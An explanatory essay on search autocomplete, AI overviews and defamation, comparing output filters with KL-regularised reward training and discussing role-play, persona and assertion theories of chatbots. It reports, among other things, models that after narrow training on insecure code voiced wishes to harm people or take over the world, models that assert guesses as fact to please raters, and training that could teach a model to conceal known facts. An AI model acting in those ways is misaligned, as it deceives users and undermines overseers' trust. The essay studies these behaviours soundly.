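| "are jews [evil]", Google, 2016 | Question | Earlier users | Hatred of a group | Deletion | Suggestions that stayed looked approved |
| Gmail Smart Compose, 2018 | Next word, "him" | Language model | Assumed that an investor was a man | Block on gendered pronouns | Correct guesses disappeared too |
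| Chinese names, Bing, 2022 | Missing names | Earlier users | Censorship | Microsoft said it fixed an error | None apparent |
| TikTok, 2025 | Search offered before any typing | Unknown | Sexual searches shown to children | Withdrawal of some suggestions | A broad filter could also hide sources of help |
| Munich publishers, 2026 | Full answer | Google's AI, from web pages | False accusations | Injunction | Google has to check answers or show fewer |

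In six of these eight cases, the suggested text may well have been an accurate prediction. People do search for names together with "fraud", and most investors may be men. More accurate predictions would not have helped the people who complained, because they objected to things that a prediction score doesn't measure, such as whether an accusation was true or where a search would lead a child.

Companies mostly responded by deleting text. Leidinger and Rogers describe how search engines spent years patching whichever suggestion was in the news, then suppressed suggestions about related groups too. They compare today's warnings that a language model may produce shocking text with the search engines' old disclaimer that offensive results were "organic".

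Two of the cases don't fit this pattern. Bing's critics objected to what its filter had left out, and an accurate prediction would have solved the problem. In Munich, the AI itself made the false connection, so Google couldn't point to a record of users' searches as the source.

The longer a suggestion is, the less of it users have usually written, and the harder it is for a company to attribute the words to them. This is only a tendency, since Smart Compose's "him" was a single word that came from a language model, and the Berlin judges treated whole paragraphs of AI text as a new format for search results.

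### Two ways to change a predictor

In the example from the first section, 50% of the people who keep typing after Jan Muster's name add "photographer", 30% add "fraud" and 20% add "berlin". Suppose a model has learned these probabilities, and its developers don't want it to write "fraud".

They can put a filter after the model that deletes "fraud" and leaves the other two words, which together had a probability of 70%. Dividing each word's probability by 0.7 makes the two add up to 100% again, so "photographer" rises to 71.4% and "berlin" to 28.6%. The model has not changed, so "fraud" would return if someone switched the filter off.

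Alternatively, the developers can train the model with a *reward*, a number that measures how good an output is. In preference training, the reward often comes from a second model that has learned from people's comparisons of replies. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, because otherwise the model may lose its command of ordinary language while it chases a high score. They look for the probabilities π that maximise

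average reward − β × D(π, π_ref)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones. It is the average of log(π / π_ref) over the new model's outputs, and it is zero if nothing has changed. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives the best solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

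- x is the text so far, here Muster's name, and y is a possible continuation.
- π_ref(y | x) is the probability of y in the original model, and π*(y | x) is its probability after ideal training.
- r(x, y) is the reward for y.
- β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. According to *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), it determines how much reward is needed to justify moving a given distance from the original model.
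- Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) over all continuations. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Suppose "fraud" has a reward of −3, the other two words have 0, and β is 1. Since exp(0) is 1, the 50% and the 20% stay the same at first. But exp(−3) is about 0.05, which cuts the 30% for "fraud" to 1.5%. The three figures now add up to 71.5%, and dividing by this total leaves "fraud" with 2.1%. A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started:

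| Continuation | Original | Reward, β = 3 | Reward, β = 1 | Reward, β = 0.5 | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photographer | 50% | 61.7% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| fraud | 30% | 13.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| berlin | 20% | 24.7% | 28.0% | 28.5% | 28.6% |

Training stops at 2.1% rather than zero because, with β at 1, removing the rest would raise the average reward by 0.06 but increase the penalty for drift by 0.08.

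Whether 2% is low enough depends on how the system uses the probabilities. A chat model that samples its words from them would still write "fraud" about 200 times in 10,000 replies. A search engine that lists the three most likely continuations would show "fraud" every time, in third place instead of second, so it would still need a filter or a minimum probability.

A very small β causes a different problem. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward among those the original model could produce. If "photographer" had a reward of 0.1 and "berlin" had 0, a model trained with β at 0.02 would write "photographer" 99.7% of the time, so a slight preference among the raters would almost eliminate a harmless alternative. Some developers accept this risk. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several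 projects that improved performance with no penalty.

The formula describes an ideal result. Developers can't list every possible reply and adjust each one, so they use approximate methods, and a model that behaves well in one setting may not in another. When Leidinger and Rogers removed the chat format from their prompts, for example, Llama-2's toxic replies rose from 1 to 136.

### Neither step checks the accusation

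The filter gives "fraud" 0% and the training gives it 2.1%, whether a court convicted Muster of fraud last year or he has never broken a law. The filter depends on a list of words and the training on a reward, and neither calculation uses any information about what Muster did.

This is easy to miss because the formula looks like Bayes' rule for updating a belief from evidence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL* calls it a generalised Bayesian update, in which the original model is the starting belief and exp(r/β) takes the place of the evidence. In an ordinary update about Muster, the evidence might be a court record, and one would ask how likely that record would be if he were guilty. Here the "evidence" is how much the raters like a continuation. The result is a better estimate of what to write, which is different from a better estimate of whether he is a fraudster.

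A reward can carry information about the truth if the raters check the facts. They could consult court records, for instance, and give −3 only to false accusations. The model would then learn something about the people they had checked, and it might also learn a useful habit, such as not accusing private individuals without a source. But if nobody has checked Muster, the model needs evidence about him when it answers. The Munich judges had a check at that stage in mind when they wrote that Google could compare an overview with the pages behind it.

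Raters who don't check a model's claims may reward it for stating guesses as facts. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on human feedback leads models to assert things without access to any justification. In its example, a model says that a meeting is at 3 p.m. although it can't see the user's calendar. The criticism is fair where raters prefer a confident reply and can't tell that it is a guess. But the problem is the choice of reward, not training with rewards, because developers could reward the model for replying that it has no access to the calendar. Developers who reward whatever users click on or approve of can also end up changing what users want, as the work on performative prediction shows.

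### Playing a character

Some writers doubt that a language model endorses anything it produces, because it begins as a predictor. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by janus, compares such a model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person carrying out a plan, and they don't share the person's goals. Similarly, a model that predicts text well can produce characters with any goals, including characters with opposite goals in the same story. If one of those characters calls Muster a fraud, it would be a mistake to treat the accusation as the model's own view.

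Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply this idea to chatbots. In their account, a chatbot is "role-play all the way down", with no true voice behind the characters. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When a person asks a chatbot to think of an object, it gives answers that are consistent with each other without ever choosing an object. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers.

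Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can't sincerely believe a falsehood or deliberately deceive anyone. Their example is a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If it names France as the champion, it resembles a person with an outdated belief, but in their view it is only playing a knowledgeable assistant from the standpoint of 2018.

The twenty questions example is weaker evidence about newer systems. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot could write the object down in a hidden monologue and then keep to it, and that their paper is mainly about the base model, before any training with rewards.

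Even if the account is correct, it doesn't settle whether a company endorses the text. An actor who plays a doctor on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. If a clinic hired the same actor to see patients, it could not excuse a false diagnosis by saying he was only playing a part. People who ask a search engine whether a publisher cheats its customers aren't watching a performance either. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they write that the difference between doing something and merely playing a role begins to look moot once a chatbot can affect the world.

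### Copying people's mistakes

Training a model to predict text can also teach it to repeat common mistakes. In an invented example, 100 training texts answer the same medical question, 60 with a popular mistake and 40 correctly. Under the usual logarithmic rule, a model that assigns a probability of 60% to the mistake and 40% to the correct answer has an average penalty of 0.67. A model that assigns 90% to the correct answer and 10% to the mistake has a penalty of 1.42, more than twice as high. Training on prediction alone therefore pushes the model towards the mistake. *Simulators* makes the same point, describing GPT as "not optimized to be correct but rather realistic".

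A predictor can still be more accurate than the average writer, because texts differ and a good predictor uses the context. If the question appears in a medical textbook, the correct answer may follow 95% of the time, and the model should predict that. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can't reliably predict without learning to multiply.

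Users of early models tried to get better answers by changing the context. *Simulators* quotes a Reddit user who got the correct answer after telling the AI to simulate a "supersmart version of itself". One success is weak evidence, and *Simulators* warns that no such prompt is guaranteed to bring out everything a model knows. Developers therefore test truthfulness separately from prediction. Leidinger and Rogers note that Llama-2's developers used the 2022 benchmark TruthfulQA to evaluate their safety training.

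Completing "garlic" with "cures cancer" can be a good prediction of what a user will type, but an assistant that repeats this common false belief as medical advice has failed.

### Whether a chatbot can assert anything

Philosophers distinguish between asserting a sentence and merely uttering it. Someone who tests a microphone by saying "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" has not asserted anything, although the sentence is true. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) hold that a speaker can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing something and the people who deal with it can sanction the speaker.

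In their view, base models fail the first requirement. Models with further training for correctness may pass it but still fail the second. Williams and Bayne (2024) explain why in *Chatting with Bots*. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on their ratings can make the chatbot respond to their judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for the chatbot itself. They compare the chatbot to a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough people press a button to report wrong readings, though nobody would say that the complaints had punished it.

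Williams and Bayne think that a flat denial leaves too much unexplained. Chatbots often defend a statement, give reasons for it and withdraw it when shown that it is wrong. People also treat a falsehood in a factual answer differently from one in a short story they asked for. Williams and Bayne also cite research that found activity patterns inside language models that track whether a statement is true. When researchers shifted these patterns, the models treated false statements as true.

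Williams and Bayne therefore propose a middle category, *proto-assertion*. A toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked about the day may only partly understand the word, other people's minds and the rules about telling the truth, but is still doing something close to asserting. They argue that chatbots also have some of the abilities involved in asserting, although not the same ones as a toddler.

The category describes chatbots well but does little to help readers decide what to believe. Parents know that a child's "zoo!" may refer to last week's visit. An AI Overview that begins with "Yes" reads like an adult's considered answer, so readers get no comparable hint to be careful.

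Butlin and Viebahn's first requirement is more useful for comparing the cases. A search suggestion's function is to match what the user is about to type, and it can do this perfectly without describing Muster. An AI Overview's function is to inform people about the subject of their search, which makes it much closer to an assertion, even if the same kind of model produced both.

Their second requirement raises the question of whom to hold responsible. One proposal treats the chatbot as a proxy, like a child whose father sends her to a shop to ask for flour. The child speaks, but the request is her father's. Williams and Bayne object that a chatbot usually has no clear equivalent of the father, because no person decides what it will write. Löhr (2025) also argues in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that proxies can't close the gap in responsibility. On this view, responsibility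 seems to belong to the chatbot, so either chatbots don't really speak or people need a broader idea of responsibility.

In LG München I, the Munich judges avoided this dilemma by holding Google responsible for the text, which a court can do without deciding whether the AI asserted anything. Their ruling closed what the law firm DAC Beachcroft calls a "liability gap". Unlike the thermometer's button, the injunction also works as a sanction, because Google has an interest in avoiding a fine.

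### How training forms an assistant's character

In a February 2026 account for the AI company Anthropic, Marks and colleagues develop the idea of role-play for models that have had further training. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter version for general readers, compares the model after its first stage of training to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine". To predict stories and conversations, the model learns to simulate many kinds of characters. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character.

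If this is correct, a reward affects more than the reply that receives it. The formula for π* changes the probability of each continuation separately, according to its reward. In a real model, training on one kind of reply can change the answers to unrelated questions. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would write the reply. In their main example, a model trained to write insecure code also produced replies expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. In another, a model trained to use archaic names for birds stated that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century.

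When researchers changed the training prompts to explicitly request insecure code, the same code no longer made the model harmful in other ways. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

Marks and colleagues also cite evidence from models' internal features. Some of these features are active when a model reads text in which people are sarcastic, secretive or flattering. If researchers strengthen those features, the Assistant begins to behave the same way. This suggests that the model builds the Assistant from what it has learned about people.

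On this account, a developer who trains a model to stop calling Muster a fraud may also change its character more broadly. If the training examples show an assistant that declines to accuse someone because it has found no evidence, the model may learn to be careful in general. If they show an assistant that has read about a conviction and pretends not to know, the model may learn to conceal things. Both sets of examples make the word "fraud" less likely, so a test that only counts the word would not tell them apart. A filter avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model, but it leaves the model's character as it was.

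One reason to be cautious about the account is that many of the surprising results came before the explanation, and it is often easy to imagine afterwards a character who would do two apparently unrelated things. The account would have more support if it correctly predicted such results. Marks and colleagues are also unsure how complete it is. Anthropic adds that longer and more intensive training may make future models less like characters, and that the scale of this training already grew substantially during 2025.

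The account also weakens the defence that a chatbot is only playing a part. A base model's character depends largely on the user's prompt, but the company behind a commercial assistant has chosen its character, trained it to be knowledgeable and helpful, and offered it to the public under a brand name. The company chose to have this character answer factual questions, even if it may not have chosen a particular false sentence.

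### Where the comparison with autocomplete fails

Unlike a query from a search log, a sentence from a language model may be new. The model can write that a court in Kassel convicted Muster in 2019, even if nobody has written that before. The probability it gives the sentence doesn't measure how many people believed, wrote or searched for the claim.

The comparison also fails because a chat model can answer questions rather than only suggest searches. The Munich judges made this distinction in paragraph 42 of their ruling, and it makes a false answer worse than a suggestion. But developers of a chat model can also do more than show or withhold the word "fraud". The model can ask which Jan Muster the user means, or explain that people search for the accusation but that it has found no court record.

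Filters use that room poorly. In another invented example, a user asks whether Muster is a fraud, and a model gives an accusation 60% of the time, an informative reply that it has found no evidence 10% of the time, and a refusal 30% of the time. Blocking the accusation with a filter raises the informative reply to 25% and the refusal to 75%, but leaves their relative likelihood unchanged. Training can make the informative reply more likely relative to the refusal. With β at 1 and rewards of −3 for the accusation, 1 for the informative reply and 0 for the refusal, the accusation falls to 5%, the informative reply rises to 45% and the refusal rises to 50%.

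The informative reply is good only if it is true. If developers reward a model for writing "I have found no evidence" whether or not it has searched, it will also write this about convicted fraudsters. They have to reward the sentence only when it matches what the model's search returned.

Such replies also depend on the distinction between mentioning a claim and adopting it, which a one-word suggestion can't express. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models recognise this distinction, using a puzzle that the philosopher G. E. Moore described in 1942. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it, because asserting something normally implies believing it. The oddness disappears if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud.

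The researchers gave 12 models a story about a pupil called Robin. In one version, Robin sincerely states that the side gate is closed and adds, "but I don't believe that". In the other, Robin reads the sentence about the gate from a worksheet, as the teacher has asked, and then adds the same comment. Acceptance of Robin's words was 53 percentage points higher in the second version when the models reasoned before answering, and 40 points higher when they did not.

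Two comparisons support the researchers' interpretation. The worksheet story raised acceptance of an ordinary sentence with no contradiction by only 6 points with reasoning and 15 without. When Robin instead said, "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet, acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So most of the models were responding to whether Robin was reading the claim or making it, not just to the classroom setting.

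A second part of the study makes the result less impressive. Zheng and colleagues asked each model what it could say in various situations, and separately what a speaker's words revealed about the speaker. The answers did not match. When the evidence supported a claim that the speaker didn't believe, the models selected only the denial of the claim. But when they were given the puzzling sentence as someone else's words, they answered that the speaker could be in that same situation. The mismatch was more common when the models reasoned first.

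Their written reasoning suggests why. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of cases, so they seem to have recalled a known puzzle and applied its rule. A rule may be enough for a worksheet, but a model may not apply the distinction to an unfamiliar case, such as a law firm's warning about one company that turns up in a search for another. The experiment also asked the models to judge Robin's words rather than write their own, so a model could pass it and still begin an answer about Muster with "Yes".
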